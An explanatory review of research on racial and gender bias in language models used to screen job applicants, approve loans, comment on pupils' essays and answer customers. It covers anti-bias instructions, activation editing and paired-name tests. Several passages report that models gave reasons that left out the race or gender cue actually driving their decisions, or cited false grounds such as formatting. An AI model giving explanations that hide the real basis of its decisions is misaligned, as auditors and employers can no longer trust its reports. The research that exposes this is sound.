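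Gao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training developers do after a model has learned to predict text. In their view, this training first overcorrected the bias in the text and then became more precise. The OpenAI models fit that explanation, but GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, still favours Black applicants. The evidence for the earlier, pro-white stage also comes from GPT-3.5 alone.

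Most of these gaps are small. Only Claude 3 Haiku fails the four-fifths rule, in its treatment of men. It called back about 25% of applicants overall, so a gap of 5.8 points means it called back roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of about 0.79.

A model can respond to names even when the average gap between white and Black applicants is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,775 of the 24,024 pairs, or 7.4%, compared with only 5.8% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-5.4-mini's differences favoured the white applicant 871 times and the Black applicant 904 times, so they nearly cancelled out. A rejected applicant might reasonably object that a different name would have got her the interview, even if the model's errors favour both groups equally often.

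### How an instruction can overshoot

Suppose an instruction raises the log-odds of a yes for Black applicants by 0.3 relative to white ones. That might happen because text about discrimination in hiring often concerns employers who reject Black applicants. The instruction would produce equal treatment in a model that starts with a bias of 0.3 against Black applicants, but if a model already favours them by 0.1, it would increase that bias to 0.4. An instruction that helped with a 2023 model could therefore make a later one less fair.

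Nobody has shown that instructions work in quite this way, but Christian and Mazor did find that an instruction can reverse a model's bias. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 in log-odds. When they asked it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95. In the same scenario, Qwen favoured women by 0.22 at first, and men by 1.19 after they told it not to discriminate. So an instruction doesn't always shift a model towards the group that people usually discriminate against, and the direction of the shift is hard to predict.

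The clearest case of overshooting involves bias towards the user, rather than race or gender. Christian and Mazor also asked the models to judge disputes between the user and somebody else. GPT-4.1 favoured the user by an average of 9.34 in log-odds. When the researchers told it not to be biased in the user's favour, it favoured the other party by 5.94.

A company that relies on an instruction therefore has to retest it whenever the company changes models. The test should use the full prompt, since details about the company can undo the instruction's effect.

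### Why results differ on who benefits

Researchers disagree about which groups language models favour, and different models are only part of the reason. Four of the studies above include GPT-3.5, and three of them show how much the results can differ:

| Study | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Signs of identity | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to a phone interview for an entry-level job | Name | White and male applicants |
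| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate an applicant for a teaching job from 1 to 5 | Name, pronouns and other details | Women and minority applicants |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations and wording | Men |

Gaebler and colleagues ruled out some explanations for their result. The pattern remained when they left out the interviews, when they stopped asking for a written summary before the rating, and when they replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The type of job and the form of the answer are still possible explanations. Because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, the three groups also may not have tested exactly the same model.

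A model's bias can depend on the kind of output. In the experiment by Gerszberg and colleagues, most models favoured women in hiring but suggested lower salaries for them. One plausible reason is that women earn less than men in much of the text that models learn from, so a model that predicts a typical salary reproduces the gap. Developers may also have worked harder to prevent bias against women in hiring recommendations than in salary estimates. An employer who finds that an instruction equalises interview decisions still knows little about whether the same model will suggest equal salaries.

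Bias also depends on how a prompt indicates race or gender. In the mortgage experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's bias against Black applicants was much larger when the prompt stated their race than when only a name suggested it. Stereotyped wording in Keita and colleagues' résumés accounted for much of the male advantage in salary. An instruction to ignore gender might have no effect on that part of the advantage, because a word such as "decisive" isn't a statement of gender.

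### Models that pass a direct test

Asking a model about its principles may not reveal whether its decisions are biased. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a 2025 survey of the field, gives the example of asking whether men are better at leadership. A model may reject the premise and warn against gender bias, yet still make biased decisions.

Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, tested this on eight models trained to avoid offensive stereotypes. They adapted the implicit association test, in which people pair groups with evaluations under time pressure. Because a model can't be hurried like a person, the researchers gave it names or groups and a list of words to match with them, with no room to explain. For example, a model might have to assign "office" and "kitchen" to Ben and Julia. A second task asked for decisions that compared two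 people, because psychologists have found that comparisons reveal bias better than separate judgements do. The tests used more than 33,000 prompts across 21 stereotypes.

*Could you be wrong* (2025) summarises the published version of the research and reports that most of the models passed explicit tests of bias but still made stereotyped associations. It proposes asking the model "could you be wrong?" after it answers, and illustrates this with one of the word-matching prompts.

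An anti-bias instruction resembles an explicit test because it names the subject openly. A model may generate an explanation that it judged only skills and experience, but the explanation is not evidence that it did. Bai and colleagues' second task is a reason to test an instruction on choices between two candidates as well as on separate scores. However, the Sydney résumé experiment showed that forcing a model to choose between equal candidates can exaggerate a bias that rarely matters when the model can declare a tie.

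### Whether the model still picks the better candidate

An instruction can equalise treatment by making a model worse at its job, for instance if the model starts to approve everyone. An employer therefore also needs to know whether the model can tell better applicants from worse ones.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this without relying on human recruiters' opinions. They took 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a résumé that met each job's requirements. They then made a weaker version by deleting one to three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding one to three preferred ones, so that one candidate in each pair was better qualified by design. The model being tested could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

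Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time overall. When the two candidates differed in only one qualification, it picked the better one 87% or 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so 83% or 90% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B only 44% or 50%. Most models erred by failing to choose, which a human could still review, rather than by picking the weaker candidate. Accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points on real résumés from Reddit, so the original figures are probably too high.

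The researchers also made pairs of candidates with equal qualifications but different signs of race and gender, where the right answer was to decline to choose. Many models chose someone anyway and sometimes gave a false reason, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar. When awards or memberships stated the candidates' identity, models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for Black men, Black women and white women. When required to choose, most models picked white men least often, but GPT-5 picked all four groups at nearly equal rates.

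Castleman and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at recognising qualifications and still be unfair. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate model but also among those with unequal selection rates. An employer could test a model with and without an anti-bias instruction, using pairs of equally qualified candidates and pairs in which one candidate is better. The instruction is worth keeping if it makes the choices between equal candidates more even and the model still picks the better candidate as often as before.

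## Instructions under realistic conditions, and editing the model's internals instead

An anti-bias instruction that works in a test of this kind can still fail once the employer adds ordinary details about the company and the job. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed this on three commercial language models and four that anyone can download. They took about 110 real résumés of information technology workers, added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate, yes or no.

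Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

- a brief reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal
- a warning from Anthropic's earlier experiments, which forbids the model to favour historically disadvantaged groups as well as to penalise them
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements
- three paragraphs on fair hiring, which mention that a language model might favour one group even with good intentions.

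In the simple version of the test, the prompt gave no details about the employer. In the realistic version, the employer was Meta, hiring in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle, and the prompt included text about the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the gaps in interview rates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means Black or female candidates had the higher rate.

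| Model | Black minus white, simple | Black minus white, Meta | Female minus male, simple | Female minus male, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

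In the simple version, GPT-4o favoured women, but the other gaps were close to zero. With the Meta text, every average gap favoured Black or female candidates, though Gemma-2's gender gap was negligible. Mistral selected 45.5% of Black candidates and 33.9% of white candidates for interview, an impact ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

No instruction worked best for every model. Mistral's racial gap was 4 points under the warning against favouring either group, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three instructions. But Gemini's gap under the same warning was nearly 11 points, twice as large as under the request to check for hidden assumptions. The instructions didn't remove the bias. They may have reduced it, but Karvonen and Marks report no results without an instruction to compare against.

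The simple test may also have hidden some bias because it was too easy to pass. Mistral accepted about 87% of candidates on it, but only 40% with the Meta text. Mistral's racial gap grew sixfold in percentage points but only roughly tripled in log-odds, from about 0.17 to 0.49. The added context therefore seems to have strengthened the effect of race as well as making it more visible.

### Which details bring the gap back

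Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps. They deleted the section about varied backgrounds and accessibility and repeated the test on the three commercial models, but the gaps stayed about the same size. The models also favoured Black and female candidates when the employer was Palantir and the job was in Texas.

So diversity language probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it still could, because Palantir also asks in its text for people from a wide range of backgrounds. The company names also remained, and models may have learned to associate large technology companies with certain hiring practices, but the experiment didn't test this.

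How selective the employer wants to be also affects the racial gap. The researchers asked the commercial models to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering, which reduced the gap under the Meta text to 0.2 points for Gemini and 3.8 for GPT-4o. They then told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, and the gaps rose to 7.2 and 4.6 points. Under that instruction, GPT-4o accepted about 24% of women and 16% of men, an impact ratio of 0.67.

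The effect of a detail also depends on the model. When the researchers combined General Motors' culture text with the demand for the top 10%, Mistral's racial gap was 5.7 points, about half its gap at Meta. Gemma-2's gap was 5.3 points, more than twice its gap at Meta. An employer therefore can't rely on a test that a vendor ran on the same model with a different customer's prompt.

Removing names didn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés listing membership in the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The four downloadable models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 2.3 to 7.6 points. A college can also signal prestige or a particular course of study, so race may not explain the whole gap.

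### Reasons that leave out the cause

Karvonen and Marks checked whether a company could enforce an anti-bias rule by reading the reasons a model gives. They searched the models' explanations for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o review them. They looked only at conditions with a statistically significant gap, and found no explanation that mentioned either attribute.

They then tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the race or gender signal, but the written reasoning never cited either as a factor. Some of these decisions may have changed by chance, but chance can't plausibly explain the overall gap.

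In one example, Claude read the same résumé from a military IT specialist under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It recommended interviewing Williams because her technical skills would transfer from government work. It rejected Baker partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who hadn't read the other.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found similar omissions with an automated method. One language model proposes details that might affect a decision, such as religion or writing style, and rewrites each application with and without them. A detail counts as a bias if it changes acceptance rates and the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

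On the same set of résumés, five of seven models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, usually without mentioning it. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than most in the earlier study. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the models reasoning before they answered. They also found unmentioned biases in loan decisions, including a preference for formal writing. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12% of the decisions that changed.

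Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned one race-related factor 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But its loan decisions often mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant. A reviewer who flagged every mention of race would therefore flag Grok far more often than GPT-4.1, whether or not Grok's decisions were more biased.

Research in medicine provides more direct evidence that race can affect a model's judgments without appearing in its explanations. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal calculations into separate features. They found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine use and imprisonment. When they strengthened this feature in two Gemma-2 models, the share of patients judged to be at risk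 of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points for one model and 80 for the other. The models' explanations never gave race as a reason.

Reading the explanations can therefore reveal a model that openly breaks the rule, but an auditor still has to change the name and compare the decisions to find hidden bias.

### Shifting the model's activations to a midpoint

Instead of asking a model to ignore race, a developer can alter the numbers that carry information about race inside it. For every word or piece of a word, each layer of the model (a stage of its calculation) produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks edited these activations in four steps:

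1. Run the model on texts with signs of one group or the other, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u). The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.
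4. When the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The term v·u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction, and the formula moves that value to the midpoint. For gender, the developer finds another direction and midpoint and subtracts a second term of the same form. Karvonen and Marks applied both corrections at every layer and every word. They found the directions using short scenarios from Anthropic's earlier study, so the résumés tested whether the directions worked on unfamiliar text.

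Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary equally. The average activation is (4, 5) for white candidates and (1, 1) for Black candidates. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 6.4 and 1.4 along this direction, and their midpoint is b = 3.9.

Now take two equally qualified candidates:

| | White candidate | Black candidate |
|---|---|---|
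| Activation v | (5, 3) | (2, −1) |
| Position along u | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Distance from the midpoint | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Edited activation v′ | (4.1, 1.8) | (4.1, 1.8) |

After the edit, the model can't distinguish the two. The edit preserves any difference at right angles to u, so the model could still recognise a better candidate if qualifications lay in that direction. But if an extra year of experience adds (1, 0) to the activation, that change lies partly along u. The edit shrinks its length from 1 to 0.8, so the model also loses some information about experience.

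A simpler method moves everyone to zero along u instead of to the midpoint. In the example, zero lies outside the range between the two averages (1.4 to 6.4), so the edit could put the model in a state that rarely occurs otherwise. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing the race and gender directions left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They took the idea of a reference point other than zero from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024), which used it to control whether a model refuses a request. In one of the models in that paper, using a nonzero reference point also prevented the nonsense text that zeroing produced.

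### What the edit achieved and what it cost

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four downloadable models. The table shows the results for these models with the Meta text, again in percentage points, where a positive number means the model favoured Black or female candidates. The last column shows the change in each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Racial gap, before and after | Gender gap, before and after | Largest gap under any one instruction after editing | Change in MMLU score |
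|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | 4.1 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 5.4 | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 1.8 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 | 1.4 | −0.48 |

The edit also reduced the gaps in the General Motors and college tests. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. This is a large improvement, and the college result is especially useful because the edit worked without a list of colleges that might reveal race.

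However, the 2.5% limit applies to averages over the four instructions, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. The edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another, which contributed to an average of 0.7. An employer would use only one of the four instructions. Each of these figures rests on only about 220 decisions per group, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

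Edits that equalize treatment can also change how many people get interviews. The edited Mistral closed the racial gap by accepting fewer Black candidates, 32.7% instead of 45.5%, while its rate for white candidates stayed about the same, at 33.2%. Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, higher than the rate for either racial group before the edit, so removing a racial preference can't fully explain the increase.

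MMLU doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a good candidate, so an employer would need to test that separately. All the edited models still had an anti-bias instruction in their prompts, so the results don't show how well editing works alone.

### Does an edit work with a different prompt?

An earlier attempt at editing was less successful. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, using invented university and job applicants. They measured bias by giving each applicant profile Asian, Black, Latino and white names in turn and calculating how much the yes-or-no decisions varied. Their score runs from 0, when the name never matters, to 50, when every profile succeeds with names from two groups and fails with names from the other two.

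Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring bias score from 8.6 to 20.3. Stronger wording lowered the score to zero, but only because the model rejected every applicant, which made it useless for hiring.

Nguyen and Tan then searched for the part of Gemma's activations that represented race. They trained a program to find a set of directions in the activations where swapping two applicants' values would change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. The two swaps had matching effects in up to 85% of test cases. Replacing each applicant's values along these directions with the average over all applicants reduced the bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 for university admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring.

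The directions found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, where the profiles followed a similar format. But when the researchers presented the admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the same edit cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. The edit worked even less well on other tasks in LLaMA.

Karvonen and Marks's edit may have carried over better because they used larger models, found their directions from varied scenarios instead of one template, and edited every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last word of the prompt. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so a developer can't assume that an edit will still work with a new prompt format.

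Ahsan and Wallace found that editing can have the same weakness as instructions. They asked a Gemma-2 model to invent patients who abused cocaine, and 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the model's internal feature for Black patients reduced it to 46%. But the edit did not reliably reduce bias when the models assessed detailed clinical notes.

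### What an edit can leave behind

The edit moves every activation to the same point along one direction, but other traces of race or gender can remain. For example, one group's activations along another direction might all be 0, while half of the other group's are −1 and half are +1. Both groups average 0, so comparing averages shows no difference, but a program that measures each activation's distance from the average can still tell members of the two groups apart.

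*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that three methods for changing the gender in Llama-2-7B's activations left enough traces for a separate program to recover the original gender 89% to 99% of the time. A more complex method reduced this to 63%, but it also removed information about the person's profession, lowering the program's accuracy at identifying it from 56% to 50%.

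Remaining traces don't necessarily affect decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), changing an internal direction associated with expertise changed how often models hired people, but hiring did not differ significantly between demographic groups. By contrast, Tripathy and Buckmann found that amplifying the internal race signal could reverse nearly all of the affected decisions in models with no racial gap in mortgage approvals. They used signals at least five times the average difference between the groups, so this shows a vulnerability more than a normal effect of a name. They also had another language model rewrite the prompt until it produced bias against Black names without asking for a biased result.

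A more immediate obstacle is that developers need the model's weights, the numbers set in training, to edit its activations. An employer that rents GPT, Claude or Gemini doesn't have them and would have to ask the vendor to make the edit. The models Karvonen and Marks studied are also old now, and newer ones may not need the same correction. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, had no significant average gap by race or gender in the test by Gao and colleagues.

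Karvonen and Marks covered only information technology jobs, mostly without full job descriptions, and only two races and two genders. At least the direction of the bias seems to hold for other jobs. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones.

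But the same models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. An edit for race and gender isn't designed to correct this, and correcting one bias can make another worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that methods aimed at racial bias lowered models' scores on a combined measure of language quality and stereotyping. Scores fell for race, and fell further for professions. A developer who edits out race and gender therefore needs to check how the model treats disabled applicants before and after the edit.

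## Rules for written feedback to pupils and answers to customers

An employer can count how many men and women a model selects for interview. A model that comments on an essay or answers a complaint doesn't select anyone, so it has no single rate to equalise. Two replies to the same message can differ in length, tone, accuracy, effort and what they offer.

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers complaints from 100 customers in each of two groups:

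| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who get a reply | 100 | 100 |
| Replies that include an apology | 50 | 70 |
| Replies that offer a refund | 40 | 25 |

Every customer gets a reply, and customers in group B get more apologies, but they are much less likely to get a refund. The impact ratio for refunds is 25 / 40 = 0.63, which fails the four-fifths rule. The shop will notice this gap only if someone counts the refunds.

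A general-purpose chatbot also writes stories, explains homework and fixes code, and outcomes would have to be counted separately for each use. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore proposes that developers disclose how they built a system and evaluate it on varied inputs, so that people who know the context of each use can decide what is fair. It avoids prescribing outcomes, such as selection rates within 80% of each other.

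### How to test and restrict text

The usual test is a version of the paired-name test, in which the tester sends the same request under different names, or in different dialects, and compares the replies. Since a model can answer the same message differently each time, the tester needs many replies for each name or dialect. People can compare the replies, but they are slow and often disagree about tone. A second language model is faster but may have biases of its own. A program can count words or measure how similar two texts are, but it can't tell whether the advice is good.

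A school or company can restrict the text in several ways. It can write a marking guide, or rubric, which lists what the marker should look at and describes each level of performance. It can add an output filter, a program that checks each reply and blocks unacceptable ones. Or it can give the model a standing instruction at the start of every conversation.

A filter that checks one reply at a time can catch a slur, but it will miss most of the differences the tests below detect. If a chatbot gives women slightly simpler explanations than men, each explanation looks fine on its own, and the difference appears only when somebody compares many of them.

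### A rubric that helped teachers

There is good evidence that teachers mark the same work differently depending on who they think wrote it, and some evidence that a rubric helps. Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, showed 1,549 US teachers a short account of a weekend, supposedly written by a boy in second grade (aged about seven). The text was identical except for the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in one version, suggesting a Black family, and Connor in the other, suggesting a white one.

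The teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what grade level meant. About 35% of those who read the Connor version rated it at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the Dashawn version. They then rated it with a rubric that covered only how well the boy recounted an event, on four levels from failing to recount it to a "well-elaborated" account. This time about 37% of the readers of each version gave it one of the top two ratings.

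The teachers' racial attitudes, measured by an implicit association test and a question about how warmly they felt towards each group, did not predict how biased their marks were. This fits the evidence that changing a procedure works better than trying to change attitudes. However, only 675 teachers had valid scores on the association test, so Quinn may have missed a weak relationship.

*How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, his own account in Education Next, lists other reasons for caution. The two scales had different numbers of points, which could affect how much bias each one reveals. The teachers had as long as they liked to mark one simple piece of writing by a child they didn't know. They all used the vague scale first, so the order may have mattered. If about half of the teachers read each version, the margin of error on each gap is nearly five percentage points. The first gap is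 then only just distinguishable from chance, and a small gap could have remained under the rubric.

The rubric also narrowed what teachers had to judge. A teacher deciding whether a boy recounted an event "with some detail" has less room to rely on a general impression of his ability. But that rating doesn't cover other skills, such as spelling, so a school would need a rubric with several parts.

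### Feedback from a model that knows who the pupil is

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) cites a US survey which found that one in four teachers already used generative AI to assess pupils' work. Teachers also tend to pass on AI feedback with few changes, so any bias in it is likely to reach the pupil.

Sellers of these tools promise feedback suited to each child, which gives teachers a reason to tell the model about the child. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, tested what happens when they do. They asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 3) to act as an English teacher and comment on each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half were about a landform on Mars that resembles a face. They then repeated the request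 with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation."

The essays stayed the same, but the comments changed. The table gives some of the words that most clearly distinguished one set of comments from another:

| What the prompt said about the pupil | Compared with | More common words | Less common words |
|---|---|---|---|
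| Black | White | great, experience, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Asian | White | culture, respect, academic, polished | evidence, claim, vague, confusing |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, explain, claim, data |
| English language learner | No description | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
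| Learning disability | No description | great, let's, easier, simpler | reasoning, analysis, argument |

GPT-3.5 suggested that a Black pupil write about how community service could empower "young Black leaders". GPT-4o told an Asian pupil that capitalising "I" would show "self-respect and attention to detail". White pupils got more advice on using evidence, structuring their argument and avoiding the first person.

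Praise without criticism gives a pupil less to work with when she revises. She may hear that her story is powerful but not that her second paragraph lacks evidence. Tan and colleagues point out that teachers do this too. Earlier research found that teachers, especially white ones, praise minority pupils too much and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. The models may have learned this pattern from text that people wrote.

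To measure the shift, the researchers calculated the share of words in the feedback that came from the 20 most distinctive words for each group, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic. For the list associated with Black pupils, the share was 1.0% when the prompt didn't describe the pupil, 2.9% when it said the pupil was Black, and 1.4% when it said the pupil was white. Mentioning either race therefore increased the use of these words. The percentages probably overstate the effect a little, because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback they then counted them in. The kinds of words on the lists are more informative than the size of the increase.

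Some of the changes may be what a teacher wants. A child who is still learning English may need more help with verb tenses, and a child with a learning disability may do better with shorter comments. A rule requiring identical feedback for everyone would forbid such changes. But the models corrected language and commented less on ideas. They also gave Hispanic pupils more advice on their English, although the prompt didn't include the language those pupils spoke at home.

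### Clues inside the essay

One rule is to leave race and gender out of the prompt. Tan and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects when they gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, than when they stated the pupil's race. However, a model can still pick up clues from the essay when pupils write about their own lives.

Du and colleagues tested both routes with gender. They chose 600 school essays that contained gendered words. In 300, they replaced the male words with female ones, so that a boy who dreamed of being a cowboy became a girl who dreamed of being a cowgirl. In the other 300, they replaced the female words with male ones. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then commented on both versions of every essay.

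To compare the comments, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and grows as they diverge. The researchers compared the average distance between the two sets of comments with the distances they got after shuffling the labels at random.

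Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models by more than chance would explain, though the effect was fairly small. The reverse change had no clear effect. The researchers found this contrast surprising, but the two halves of the test used different essays, and their topics may explain some of it.

In a second test, the researchers kept the essays the same and told the model that the author was John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school, or Alex at a mixed school. The effect was small in GPT-5 mini, medium in GPT-4o mini and very large in Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two DeepSeek models showed no sign of an effect. Gemini did, however, react to gendered words in the essay, which a school would have missed if it had tested the model only by changing the pupil's name.

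A distance between two sets of comments shows that they differ, but not that either is worse. Feedback on an essay about a cowgirl, for example, will naturally mention a cowgirl. The researchers therefore also read a sample of the comments. Those written for male cues more often left the choice to the pupil, with phrases such as "you could explore", while those for female cues more often told the pupil what to do.

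Neither experiment tested a rubric, a prompt with the clues removed from the essay, or an anti-bias instruction. A rubric might help by requiring every set of comments to cover evidence, structure and grammar, so that no pupil received only spelling corrections. It would have less effect on tone, because a model would still have to generate the wording of its comments, whereas Quinn's teachers only had to pick one of four levels.

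Both experiments also used prompts the researchers had written. Neither experiment tested a product in use at a school, compared the models with the pupils' own teachers, or measured whether anyone's writing got worse, so they can't show whether a pupil would get fairer feedback from software than from a teacher.

### How staff treat customers

*Racial Bias in Customer Service*, by Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, provides a human baseline for bias in customer service. It analysed more than 57,000 complaints to major US airlines on Twitter. The airlines answered fewer than half of them, so their staff had to choose whom to help, and they could see each customer's profile picture. According to a summary by the University of Pittsburgh, Black customers were 12% less likely to get a reply than similar white customers. The researchers found no such gap for Asian or Hispanic customers.

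In this observational study, the researchers compared complaints that real people had written. They adjusted for differences between customers, but only for those they could measure. They propose a form of redaction as a remedy. In Simon Business School's *Racial bias in customer service*, Rui advises airlines to remove the profile photo from what their staff see, which would leave the name and the wording of the complaint visible.

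Experiments with hotels have examined both how often staff reply and what they write. Researchers emailed about 6,000 US hotels from 12 fictitious accounts, whose names suggested different races and genders, to ask for restaurant recommendations. Sovern's *Report that Racial Bias Widespread in Customer Service* excerpts the researchers' newspaper article, which reports that hotel staff were significantly more likely to answer people with typically white names. In Behavioral Scientist's *Racism in Customer Service*, the researchers add that the discrimination is often subtle and hard to detect.

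Even a biased chatbot closes the gap in who gets a reply if it answers every message, because nobody has to choose which customers to ignore. This is an advantage over an overworked service desk. Whether the answers are equally good remains to be tested.

### What ChatGPT does with a user's name

The largest test of this comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards people the chatbot is asked to judge. ChatGPT can remember a user's first name from earlier conversations, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

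The researchers used about 1.1 million real opening messages from ChatGPT users, covering 66 common tasks such as writing a cover letter or solving a maths problem. They had six OpenAI models answer the messages as if the user had a typically male or female name, or a name typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers.

For each pair of answers, GPT-4o had to decide whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to whom. It was not told who had received which answer. In early trials, the researchers had included this information, and GPT-4o called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, even after they swapped the labels.

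Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance, so the researchers subtracted the pairs that went the other way. One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose women get education projects 60% of the time and men 50%, with engineering projects the rest of the time. Then

- the woman gets education and the man engineering in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs
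- the woman gets engineering and the man education in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of pairs.

The net rate is 10%, the difference between 60% and 50%. If both had got education projects half the time, the net rate would be zero, even though a quarter of the pairs would look sexist. Small changes in wording can also matter. The names affected the real answers when the user asked for "5" projects, but not when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

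Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. On a random sample of English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended requests. GPT-3.5-turbo's rate was above 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. In its public summary, OpenAI says that under 1% of name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype, but that figure counts only cases where the name changed the answer.

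On 19 tasks, earlier versions of four models had roughly 3 to 12 times as much bias as the finished versions. The earlier versions had learned to follow instructions but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer. When asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini told Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony about chromosomes. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

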